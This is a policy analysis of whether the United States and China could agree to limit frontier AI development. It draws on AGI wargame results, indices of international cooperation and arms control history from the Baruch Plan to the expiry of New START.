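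Agreements to slow down or to develop the final system jointly were rare. More often, the two governments began to negotiate only near the end, under time pressure, and failed to find terms that satisfied both. In the few games with an agreement, the facilitator could ask each party privately whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if the players had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched an attack, often a cyber operation, to stop the other side from finishing.

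Behaviour on safety was just as discouraging. Players representing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, and many knew the subject from their own work or training. In almost all games, facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever chose to wait.

The best endings came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and wrote strong verification into their agreements. Replacing a Democratic American president with a Republican usually disrupted trust and existing agreements. But only seven of the 43 games took place in the United States, compared with 21 in Britain, so this pattern may reflect how players imagined a Republican president more than how one would behave. Chinese companies generally acted in step with their government, while American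 companies often acted without their government's knowledge, which is a further reason to doubt that the American side would act as a single player.

One observation favours the two-player argument. In early, unstructured versions of the exercise, teams with no advanced AI research of their own and no authority over those who had it had few useful moves and barely changed the outcome. But the designers had written the rules that decided what such teams could do, so this result reflects their assumptions more than it tests the argument.

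Most of the results depend on the judgment and memory of three people, who helped to design the game, ran the sessions, judged what each action achieved, and later recalled the patterns and wrote them up. A fourth author, who had not run games, led them through a structured exercise to limit the bias, but written records from the facilitators' standard form existed for only 17 of the 43 games. The findings are given in words such as "few", "often" and "usually", with no count of how many agreements the players made or broke. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, and none took place in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also left out games with a newer design, introduced in 2023, that gives players a fuller set of policies for frontier AI.

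The role-play format may itself encourage cheating. Players know roughly when a session will end, and Oye notes that cooperation can break down if everyone knows which round is the last, because nobody can punish cheating in that round. Real governments have no fixed last round, unless they come to believe that the first AGI will be one. A player who breaks a treaty also loses nothing outside the room, whereas a president might lose an election or an ally.

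Games like these are useful for finding moves that planners had overlooked, such as an attack by the losing side, but they cannot show how likely real leaders are to make those moves. These 43 games also cannot settle whether fragmentation makes agreement harder, because the facilitators did not set out to compare high hostility with low, or two capable states with five. Testing that would require running the same scenario under each condition, counting the agreements that players reached and kept, and including enough Chinese participants that Beijing's choices did not rest on Western guesses alone.

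## Measurements of whether states are cooperating less

Researchers have built many indices from how governments vote, trade, sign treaties and leave organisations, but none directly measures coordination capacity. Most mix governments' ability to cooperate with their willingness to do so and the legal form their cooperation takes. A government may be able to cooperate but unwilling, or willing but short of the money, officials or parliamentary votes it needs. Governments that do cooperate may exchange letters that no treaty database includes, rather than sign a treaty. The difference between ability and willingness matters for AI because a president's unwillingness can end with an election, whereas officials who have never run an inspection may need years to learn how.

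### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has recorded its members' votes since 1946. The simplest way to use these records is to calculate how often two countries vote alike. If the United States and France vote alike on eight of ten resolutions one year and on only five of the same ten the next, their agreement rate drops from 80 to 50 per cent, but the rate alone doesn't show which country changed its position.

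The political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten developed a measure that can. They estimate an "ideal point" for each country in each year, which is its position on a line running from opposition to the American-led liberal order to support for it. In their model, a country's support for a resolution is

support = *β* × *θ* + noise

Here *θ* is the country's ideal point, and *β* describes how sharply, and in which direction, the resolution divides countries. A country votes yes if its support is above the upper cutoff, no if it is below the lower one, and abstains in between. Many resolutions return year after year with the same wording. The model holds *β* and the cutoffs fixed for these, so a changed vote is evidence that the country's ideal point has moved. The distance between two countries is the gap between their ideal points.

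Voeten, who maintains the database, reported the latest results in Good Authority's *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S.* (2026). The United States switched its vote on 12 repeated resolutions in 2025, more than in any earlier year, while 104 countries, including its main allies, switched on none. Most others changed one or two votes. Many of the switches concerned arms control, development aid and human rights. Voeten's comparison of each country with its own past votes shows that most of the movement was by the United States. This is better evidence than the falling agreement rates that The Guardian had read as a sign that the world was moving towards China.

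The United States also broke with its allies in votes on three new UN resolutions in February 2025, when it refused to blame Russia for invading Ukraine (Fortune, 2025). Support for pro-Ukrainian resolutions has fallen among other countries too, from 141 states just after the 2022 invasion to 79 in December 2025, according to *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael. The resolutions were worded differently, so some of the drop may reflect what each one asked for.

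The change is largely confined to the United States, but that country is central to any agreement on frontier AI. The change is in its willingness to cooperate, though, and that can be undone. In his first term, President Trump switched the American vote on seven repeated resolutions over two years, and the Biden administration reversed five of those switches in 2021.

General Assembly resolutions are seldom binding, so governments give up little by voting, and their votes mostly record public positions. The United States and the Soviet Union voted far apart during the decades when they signed arms control treaties. Two governments can disagree about nearly everything the Assembly discusses and still both want to avoid an AI disaster.

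### Fewer treaties and more informal deals

The UN Secretary-General keeps the official copies of many multilateral treaties, so new ones can be counted. In *When Structures Become Shackles*, Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) found that the number of new treaties held at about 35 a decade for half a century and then fell. The table shows their figures alongside a count of the numbered entries in the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026), which is complete to 30 April 2026. The two counts follow slightly different rules.

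| Period | Pauwelyn and colleagues | Entries in the United Nations list |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 36 | |
| 1960s | 35 | |
| 1970s | 36 | |
| 1980s | 34 | |
| 1990s | 37 | 42 |
| 2000s | 20 | 26 |
| 2010s | | 14 |
| 2020 to April 2026 | | 5 |

Five treaties in a little over six years is about eight a decade, so the number has fallen by roughly 40 per cent in each decade since the 1990s. American participation fell early, from a record 105 multilateral treaties joined in the 1990s to 62 in the 2000s, according to *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys, 2014).

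The count gives every treaty equal weight. The five most recent cover the court-ordered sale of ships, cargo documents, carriage of goods by rail, cybercrime and marine life on the high seas. The numbered entries also leave out protocols. The Paris Agreement of 2015, for example, does not appear as a new treaty because the UN files it under the climate convention of 1992. The count also excludes deals between two states, so a treaty between Washington and Beijing to limit training runs would add nothing to the total, even if it were the most important agreement of the decade.

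Lawyers disagree about why the number of new multilateral treaties fell. One explanation is that earlier treaties did their job. *Treaty Stasis* (2017) argues that a field with a sound legal framework may need only bilateral and non-binding deals to fill in the details. Frontier AI has no such framework, so this reassuring explanation does not apply to it.

Governments have also shifted toward less formal agreements. Pauwelyn and colleagues point to the G20, the Financial Stability Board and technical standards, whose number at the International Organization for Standardization grew from under 10,000 in 2000 to more than 19,000 by 2014. In the United States, non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow treaties, and *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) found that they include many of the most consequential recent deals. This part of the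 decline is a change of form and need not mean less cooperation. Informal deals also suit a fast-moving technology because governments can conclude them quickly and revise them, but governments can abandon them just as quickly, which is a serious weakness in a promise to stop training AI models.

*An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021) looked at failed attempts as well as finished treaties, and gives the most pessimistic explanation for the stagnation. States still regularly try to make new treaties. For example, governments spent years consulting on how to protect people detained in civil wars, but they could not agree even to negotiate binding rules and dropped the effort in 2018. Kravik accepts that some fields already have enough treaties, but concludes that the main constraint is that the great powers cannot negotiate new binding rules with one another.

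Kravik's explanation is the most relevant to AI because the failed attempts show that states still wanted treaties. But fragmentation cannot be the only cause, since the treaty count had already dropped in the 2000s, when the United States had no rival of comparable power.

### Leaving international bodies

Until recently, the evidence on withdrawals was fairly reassuring. The first edition of the Multilateralism Index, which tracks the international system in peace and security, human rights, climate, health and trade, showed no wave of exits. States were staying in institutions while disputing the institutions' purpose, according to The Global Observatory's *The Multilateralism Index* (2023). Nearly two years later, The Global Observatory's *Participation in the Multilateral System Has Held Steady over the Past Decade* (2024) reported that membership of existing treaties had mostly held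 steady or grown.

The same index measures participation and performance separately. Participation rose in most of the five fields over the decade while performance fell in all of them, according to Vision of Humanity's *Participation in the multilateral system remains high as performance drops*. The number of armed conflicts, for instance, rose from 39 in 2013 to 55 in 2022. This number is only a loose measure of cooperation, since wars start for many reasons that no UN body controls. Participation is also an ambiguous measure, because a government may join a body to obstruct it. Between 2006 and 2020, members of the UN Human Rights Council had worse human rights scores on average than non-members.

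In January 2026 the United States decided to leave 66 international organisations, so exits are no longer rare. But the total is a poor measure of the damage, because a small commodity study group counts as much as a major health or climate body, and a decision to leave does not take effect immediately where the rules require notice. Other governments have also left organisations without starting a general retreat. Britain and France, for example, had both withdrawn from the UN Industrial Development Organization by 2014.

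The American decision matters much more for how much other governments, including China's, will trust Washington's promises than for judging whether the other members can carry on without the United States.

### Trade and investment along political lines

Economists also study whether goods and money increasingly move between politically aligned countries. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026) includes estimates by the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, of the average political distance over which countries trade. For goods, this distance fell by about 7 per cent between 2017 and 2024.

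For example, a country that sends half its exports to a friend at distance 1 and half to a rival at distance 3 has an average distance of 2. If it moves 7 per cent of its total exports from the rival to the friend, the average falls by 7 per cent, to 1.86. World trade has therefore shifted only modestly towards friends, and its total has grown almost as fast as the world economy.

The change has been sharper between the two AI powers. American imports from China fell by about 20 per cent in the first seven months of 2025 compared with a year earlier. The political distance between the countries involved has fallen about twice as fast for newly announced foreign investment projects, such as factories and data centres, as for trade in goods. China's share of these projects dropped from 9 per cent in 2015–19 to 3 per cent in 2022–25. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic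 Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) cites an estimate that political alignment roughly doubled in importance for investment decisions between 2016 and 2022. However, investment in non-aligned economies held up or grew after 2022, so the world has not split into two closed blocs.

The accuracy of these figures depends on how political distance is measured, and economists often measure it from UN votes. The Federal Reserve's *Fragmentation?* (2025) compares such scores for 2021 and 2023. Austria's rose from −0.31 to 0.14 and Argentina's from −0.89 to −0.46, while that of the United Arab Emirates hardly changed. Russia invaded Ukraine between those dates and the General Assembly began to vote on the war, which may explain part of the increases. A study that updates its distances every year could find that trade had shifted toward or away from political allies even if trade flows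 had not changed. The swing in American votes in 2025 will make this problem worse.

Even a perfect measure of separation would not show how well rivals can cooperate. Moving supply chains into friendly countries requires those countries to cooperate with each other. Separation matters for an AI agreement mainly because it weakens enforcement.

### The Global Cooperation Barometer

The Barometer combines 41 metrics for the years 2012 to 2024 into one index. The metrics fall under five headings: trade and capital, technology, climate, health, and peace and security. Under each heading, the Forum averages the metrics of cooperative action, such as trade flows, and separately averages the metrics of outcomes, such as life expectancy. It then takes the mean of the two averages. The index is the simple average of the five headings, with 2020 set to 1.

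That index barely changed in 2024, which the Forum reads as resilience. Some of the stability comes from how the Forum built the index. The price of a lithium-ion battery is one of three outcomes under technology, and the number of UN Security Council resolutions per conflict is one of three actions under peace and security. Each has a weight of 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/3, or one thirtieth of the total, so cheaper batteries can offset a fall in the number of resolutions per conflict.

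The technology score is especially misleading for AI. It rose by about 3 per cent in 2024, helped by a recovery in trade in IT goods that the Forum links to investment in AI, so a race to build data centres raises the score for cooperation. The score has no separate metric for the growing American and Chinese restrictions on advanced technology. The Forum also had no 2024 figure for cross-border research spending and reused the earlier one.

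Five of the metrics come closer to measuring what an AI agreement would need: development aid, health aid, countries' scores under the International Health Regulations, Security Council resolutions per conflict, and peacekeeping operations per conflict. As a group they fell more than the rest, and by the end of 2024 health aid and both per-conflict measures were each more than 20 per cent below their 2019 levels. The per-conflict measures fell partly because the number of conflicts rose. The Security Council passed 46 resolutions in 2024, 8 per cent fewer than the 50 it passed in 2023, but resolutions per conflict fell further.

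The Forum also surveyed 171 current and former members of its expert councils, and 85 per cent said the world was less cooperative in 2025 than in 2024. In a separate survey of 799 executives, 57 per cent did not think that changes in cooperation had made business harder. The answers alone are not enough to tell whether the experts saw something that the 2024 data could not yet show or were reacting to a year of alarming news.

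Another survey, for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), asked which of four descriptions would best fit the politics of global cooperation in ten years. MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026* reported that 68 per cent chose a "multipolar or fragmented order" in which middle and great powers contest and enforce regional rules, up four percentage points from a year earlier. Only 6 per cent expected a revival of the American-led order. About 26 per cent expected either a contest between two superpowers or a realignment towards a new order.

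This is a forecast, and its most popular option combines having many centres of power with fragmentation, although an order can have many centres of power without fragmenting. Close to two thirds of respondents foresaw turbulent or stormy geopolitics over the next two years, but their ten-year outlook was slightly less negative, and the World Economic Forum found that geoeconomic confrontation was the only risk they expected to ease. Their answers also describe world politics in general, whereas frontier AI, with two countries far ahead, looks more like the two-superpower contest that few of them chose.

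### The treaties that states did conclude

Governments completed some ambitious agreements in the same years. Members of the World Health Organization adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after three years of negotiation, although it still lacked ratifications at the start of 2026. The High Seas Treaty, which allows states to protect marine life outside national waters, took two decades to negotiate and entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to the United Nations. States also adopted a UN convention against cybercrime in December 2024, and 65 of them signed it in Viet Nam in October 2025. Kravik's 2021 judgment that a new cyber treaty was unlikely proved too pessimistic.

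Other countries can evidently still negotiate agreements without the United States, which is outside both the Pandemic Agreement and the cybercrime convention. The High Seas Treaty needed 60 ratifications, but not any particular country's. Small groups can also negotiate agreements, as 14 economies did in September 2025 when they started a partnership on trade and investment, convened by New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

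Some of this cooperation concerns serious dangers. The Pandemic Agreement, for example, addresses a threat that can kill millions of people, which makes it comparable to some of the dangers from AI. But governments have less to gain from cheating on a pandemic agreement than on an AI agreement. Hiding an outbreak may protect a country's tourism for a few weeks, while a secret lead in AI might bring a lasting advantage.

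Kravik gives three reasons why the law of the sea has been unusually productive. Nearly all states accept its basic principles. It spreads rights and duties fairly evenly, so weaker countries have something to bargain with. Its supporters have also avoided forums where a single objection can block a text. Frontier AI has none of these advantages yet. The countries that would most readily accept limits do little frontier development, and outvoting the United States or China would not make either comply.

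Weapons treaties are weaker when the states that hold most of the weapons stay out. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is binding, but countries holding around 90 per cent of the world's stockpile took no part in negotiating it. As many as 122 states joined the talks that produced the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, but every nuclear-armed state boycotted them. A treaty limiting training runs would probably be weak for the same reason if neither AI power joined. Agreements to report incidents or share safety tests are more like the Pandemic Agreement, because other countries can start them without those two powers and still benefit, though they would learn much less because most frontier systems originate there.

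### What the trend means for AI

Governments have been making fewer binding treaties for about 25 years, and the United States has become much less willing to work through shared institutions since 2025. Most states have kept their voting positions and memberships and are still finishing some hard negotiations, so the data do not show a general loss of the ability to cooperate. Cooperation has deteriorated most in peace and security, the field whose agreements most resemble a deal between AI rivals.

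States that remain unwilling to cooperate can eventually become unable to. Multilateral peace operations had over 40 per cent fewer personnel in 2024 than in 2015, and the budgets of many international bodies are shrinking. A later government that wanted to cooperate would have to hire and train people before it could do much. This is the most plausible way the present change in American policy could cause a lasting decline in coordination capacity, but none of the indices measures it directly.

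These measurements are an even poorer guide to AI. Most of them average across nearly every country, but a limit on frontier training depends mainly on two. They also count what governments did, while the capacity to cooperate includes what governments could do if they chose to. On Fearon's theory, states may share an interest even when they are not holding talks. None of the Barometer's peace and security metrics covers inspections or arms control treaties, so the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, would not show up in them.

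The World Internet Conference group's assessment of how ready countries are to report AI incidents comes closest to a direct measure, but a single assessment can't show a trend. A useful measure would track over time how many incidents the United States and China report to each other, how quickly each replies, and whether either has let the other's experts check anything.

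## What past agreements between rival powers show

The closest precedents for a deal on frontier AI are agreements in which hostile states limited a technology that each feared in the other's hands. Since 1945, such agreements have not neatly followed the pattern we would expect if they depended on a cohesive international order, which is that they would come in periods of trust and fail in periods of rivalry. The cases can be compared by how hostile the parties were, how many had to agree, how anyone checked compliance, and whether the agreement came before or after the capability spread.

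### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium, and inspect the rest. No government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. The UN's atomic commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

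The world was less divided in 1946 than it would be for the next forty years. The United States and the Soviet Union had just won a war as allies, and the UN was new. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works give different explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on fairness, because Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

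Under the 1946 Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop work on its bomb at once and trust the United States to disarm later. That order of steps supports Boudreaux and colleagues. A cap on training compute could raise the same suspicion in Beijing today, since it might keep Chinese developers in second place. But China is closer behind than the Soviet Union was. Finke puts the American lead in AI at about seven months, whereas the Soviet Union in 1946 was three years away from its first test.

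### Agreements after the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries came close to war. Messages between the leaders took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". The agreement needed only two parties and no inspections, and neither side gave up any weapons. Both used the link during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, partly to explain what their fleets were doing. The channel for AI incidents that American officials announced in 2026 is a similar agreement.

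In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban underground tests as well, but could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union would accept two or three a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. So they banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

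That compromise made the treaty possible but also weakened it. The superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not join, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

The Cuban missile crisis gets too much credit for the 1963 test ban treaty. Negotiations had begun in 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had informally paused testing for almost three years before the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. By the time Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted a quick success, their diplomats had already worked through most of the arguments.

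Underground nuclear testing remained a problem for decades, but rivals made some progress on it together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* credits the experiment with helping later arms control agreements. Relations were already improving by then, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the 1963 treaty that rivals can cooperate in hostile times.

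The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. Seven weeks later, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Five states had tested nuclear weapons by then. Under the treaty, the other members promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament. Finke notes that states had never before voluntarily given an international body so much control.

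The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together, though it now has about 190 members. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. Its strictest obligations fell on other countries. Under a similar AI treaty, the United States and China would stop third countries from building frontier systems while continuing to build their own. That might help with misuse, but it would not limit the race between the two.

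Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American or Soviet protection instead. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built weapons. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and later tested a bomb.

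### A ban without inspectors and a limit on an industry

The Biological Weapons Convention was signed in April 1972, during détente, a period of eased Cold War tensions. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union led negotiations on a treaty that forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

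Better relations had made the treaty easier to sign but no easier to enforce. The Soviet Union expanded its programme soon afterwards, hiding much of it in a civilian organisation called Biopreparat that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no leader admitted the truth until Russian president Boris Yeltsin did in 1992.

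States tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, when the United States had no rival of comparable power. In 2001 Washington rejected the draft inspection protocol, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing commercial and defence secrets. The talks failed over this trade-off, which Coe and Vaynman describe, even though the international order was about as favourable as negotiators could have hoped for. For biological weapons, the nature of the technology seems to have mattered more than the international order.

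Industrial chemicals were easier to control. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many refrigerators and spray cans. The Soviet Union signed, but the hardest bargaining was between the United States and the European Community, whose chemical companies competed with each other. The protocol is therefore poor evidence that enemies can agree, but better evidence about how to limit a useful product that private companies make.

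Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report what they produce and trade, and members may not trade CFCs with outsiders, so a country that stayed out would lose its markets. Scientists can also check the reports by sampling the air. In 2018 they announced that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and the next year a research team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. A secret AI training run would leave no similar trace in the atmosphere.

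### How New START ended

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010 during a brief thaw, was the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Devyatkin (2026). Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The treaty was to run for ten years with one optional five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021.

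Inspections were the first part of the New START nuclear treaty to break down. The United States and Russia suspended them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Moscow refused to let the inspectors back in. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* interprets this as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. Moscow said it would still respect the treaty's limits, and it seems to have roughly done so, but compliance had become harder to verify. According to an American compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

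In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That left the two countries with no binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

Schneider (2026), who once directed strategic arms control policy at the Pentagon, defends the decision in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, pointing out that Putin's offer included no verification. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators in 2010, told the Senate that if the United States began to expand, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could. Both points are sound. A promise without inspections was worth much less than the original treaty, but accepting it for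 a year would have done the United States little harm.

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. The United States wanted limits on China's growing arsenal and on Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START did not cover. China replied that the United States and Russia should make cuts first.

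Arms limits are harder to agree on when a third power is involved. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, Russia wants as many as the United States, and China has 600. If the United States and Russia start at 1,550 each, the United States needs 2,150. Russia then builds up to 2,150, so the United States needs 2,750, and so on. No set of limits satisfies all three countries unless one changes its demands. This example is simplified, but it shows how a limit that two countries accept can become unacceptable to one of them when a third country's arsenal grows.

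Trump told *The New York Times* in January 2026 that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese", so China was not the only obstacle. New START is still the best historical evidence for the worry about fragmentation, because hostility between the United States and Russia had already ended the inspections, and China's rise gave Washington a reason not to renew the limits. But it is one case, and a different president might have accepted Putin's offer.

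Neither side announced a build-up in the months that followed. Russia's foreign minister said in February that Moscow would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. In July, a Russian envoy said that Washington was not yet talking about more warheads but was ready to draw on its reserves, according to *Гатилов*, a report for Russian state media (Mamrov, 2026). Such restraint can last for years, but neither country has the right to check whether the other is keeping to the limits.

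The rivals also kept talking. Officials from the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in October, and American officials said they had been quietly discussing China's arsenal with Beijing. CNN reported that China had proposed that the two countries visit each other's weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes an American allegation that China secretly set off a nuclear explosion of about 10 tons in June 2020. The Hiroshima bomb was about 1,500 times as powerful. An explosion that small is hard to confirm from a distance, and governments could have a similar dispute over whether an AI training run slightly exceeded an agreed limit.

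On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and agreed no limits on weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. The omission could reflect a change in China's position or just the brevity of the statement. According to Trump, Chinese officials still ask whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the Association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls the outcome "useful but woefully insufficient", because the five recognized nuclear powers have had a nuclear dialogue since 2010 with no tangible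 results.

### Hostility, numbers and timing

| | Relations | Who mattered most | Check on compliance | Capability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | Worsening | Two powers | International ownership and inspection | One state | Failed |
| **Hotline, 1963** | Hostile | Two powers | None needed | Does not apply | Lasted |
| **Partial Test Ban, 1963** | Hostile | Two powers and Britain | Detection from outside | Four states | Largely kept, but tests moved underground |
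| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968** | Hostile | Two powers, then many states | Inspections of states without bombs | Five states | Largely kept |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | Improving | Two powers and Britain, then many states | None | Several states | Soviet Union cheated |
| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | Mostly friendly | Main producers, then all states | Reports, trade rules and air samples | Many producers | Largely kept |
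| **New START, 2010** | Brief thaw | Two powers | Inspections and data exchange | Already widespread | Limits expired in 2026 |

At least for weapons, success has been linked more consistently to having two main parties than to friendly relations or a recent scare. Hostility does not distinguish the successes from the failures, since enemies reached three of these agreements and the worst cheating followed a treaty made in a friendlier period. A scare helped bring about the 1963 agreement, and the ozone hole helped bring about the 1987 one, but no comparable scare came just before the agreements of 1968, 1972 or 2010.

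The Baruch Plan was the only plan proposed before the capability had spread, and the only one that failed outright. One case can't establish that early plans always fail, and this one also demanded far more than any of the later agreements. If early plans did always fail, it would be bad news for AI, because both countries would have to build a dangerous system before they could agree not to.

The Cold War world was fragmented in only some ways. The United States and the Soviet Union were intense rivals with few economic ties, but power was concentrated in those two countries. History therefore provides fairly good evidence that hostile, economically separate powers can still reach agreements. There is much less evidence about what happens when power is spread among more countries, and the main recent example, New START, is discouraging.

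### The agreements that nobody made

A list of famous treaties is a biased sample because historians write less about deals that governments never tried to make. In 1952 a panel of American advisers that included Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush suggested that, before testing its first hydrogen bomb, the United States seek an agreement not to test such weapons. The United States never proposed this to the Soviet Union and tested one that November. The Soviet Union had its own within three years. In the early 1970s the United States led in missiles that could carry several warheads to separate targets, and the superpowers' first limits on missiles did not cover these. The Soviet Union then caught up, and both arsenals grew. In both cases the United States chose to keep a temporary lead, and American leaders now face the same choice with AI.

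The same bias makes crises look more useful than they are. If, hypothetically, rival powers had reached five agreements and four of them had followed a serious crisis, a crisis would look almost essential. But if there had been 20 such crises, only one in five would have led to an agreement. Nobody has an accepted list of real crises, but several certainly produced no agreement. The Korean War brought no nuclear limits, and the Soviet Union resumed testing during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Waiting for an AI disaster to produce a treaty would therefore be a poor plan, even if the disaster were survivable.

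States also tend to give up by treaty what they can do without. Nixon's advisers saw little military use for biological weapons beyond what US nuclear weapons already provided, and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty let both superpowers keep developing warheads through underground tests. High compliance with such treaties partly reflects how little they required. A halt to frontier training would require both governments to give up something they badly want.

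Some of the bias is in the opposite direction, because rivals also hide cooperation. Kennedy helped end the Cuban crisis by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the public did not learn of the promise for years. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes how the United States also shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. Sharing worked because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Hatz cites research by Ding, who found that more complex safety technology required much closer technical cooperation and more trust. AI safety methods may be more like this complex technology than the early locks.

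Selection bias matters less for refuting the claim that agreement requires a cohesive order, because a single clear counterexample is enough, and the 1963 treaty is one. Estimating how likely rivals are to agree would require a full count of the opportunities they missed.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear weapons policy a satisfactory template for AI arms control. Many of the works Hatz discusses are more sceptical. Hatz makes a modest case for the comparison, arguing that a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can still teach something, and that a radical proposal from 1946 can make another radical proposal easier to discuss.

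Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons, so a government might promise restraint that its companies resist. The Montreal Protocol shows that states can agree to limit private manufacturers and enforce those limits through national law. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support the limits. But CFCs brought in only a small share of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the substitutes. A company whose whole business is frontier AI has no comparable substitute to sell.

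AI also changes much faster than missiles do. Arms control negotiators could spend years deciding what to count because their definition of a warhead would still hold when they finished, but a compute limit may be out of date within months as algorithms improve. Members of the ozone treaty can tighten the limits on gases already listed without ratifying a new treaty each time, and within three years they had turned the original cut of one half into a plan for a full phase-out. An AI agreement could similarly let a technical body revise its thresholds. Its members would also want a quick way out. Finke's four months' notice of withdrawal would be shorter than the notice required in about 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. It is less certain that Washington or Beijing would accept a revision it had voted against.

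Nuclear inspectors mainly track the scarce material needed for a warhead, rather than knowledge of how to build one. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs during the Second World War, yet the Soviet Union still needed years to produce enough plutonium. Several proposals in Hatz's review would track advanced chips in much the same way. This works better for controlling training than use, because anyone with enough storage can copy a model's weights, and running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did. In that respect AI resembles germs, which a small laboratory can grow from a sample, and the record of the Biological Weapons Convention is not encouraging.

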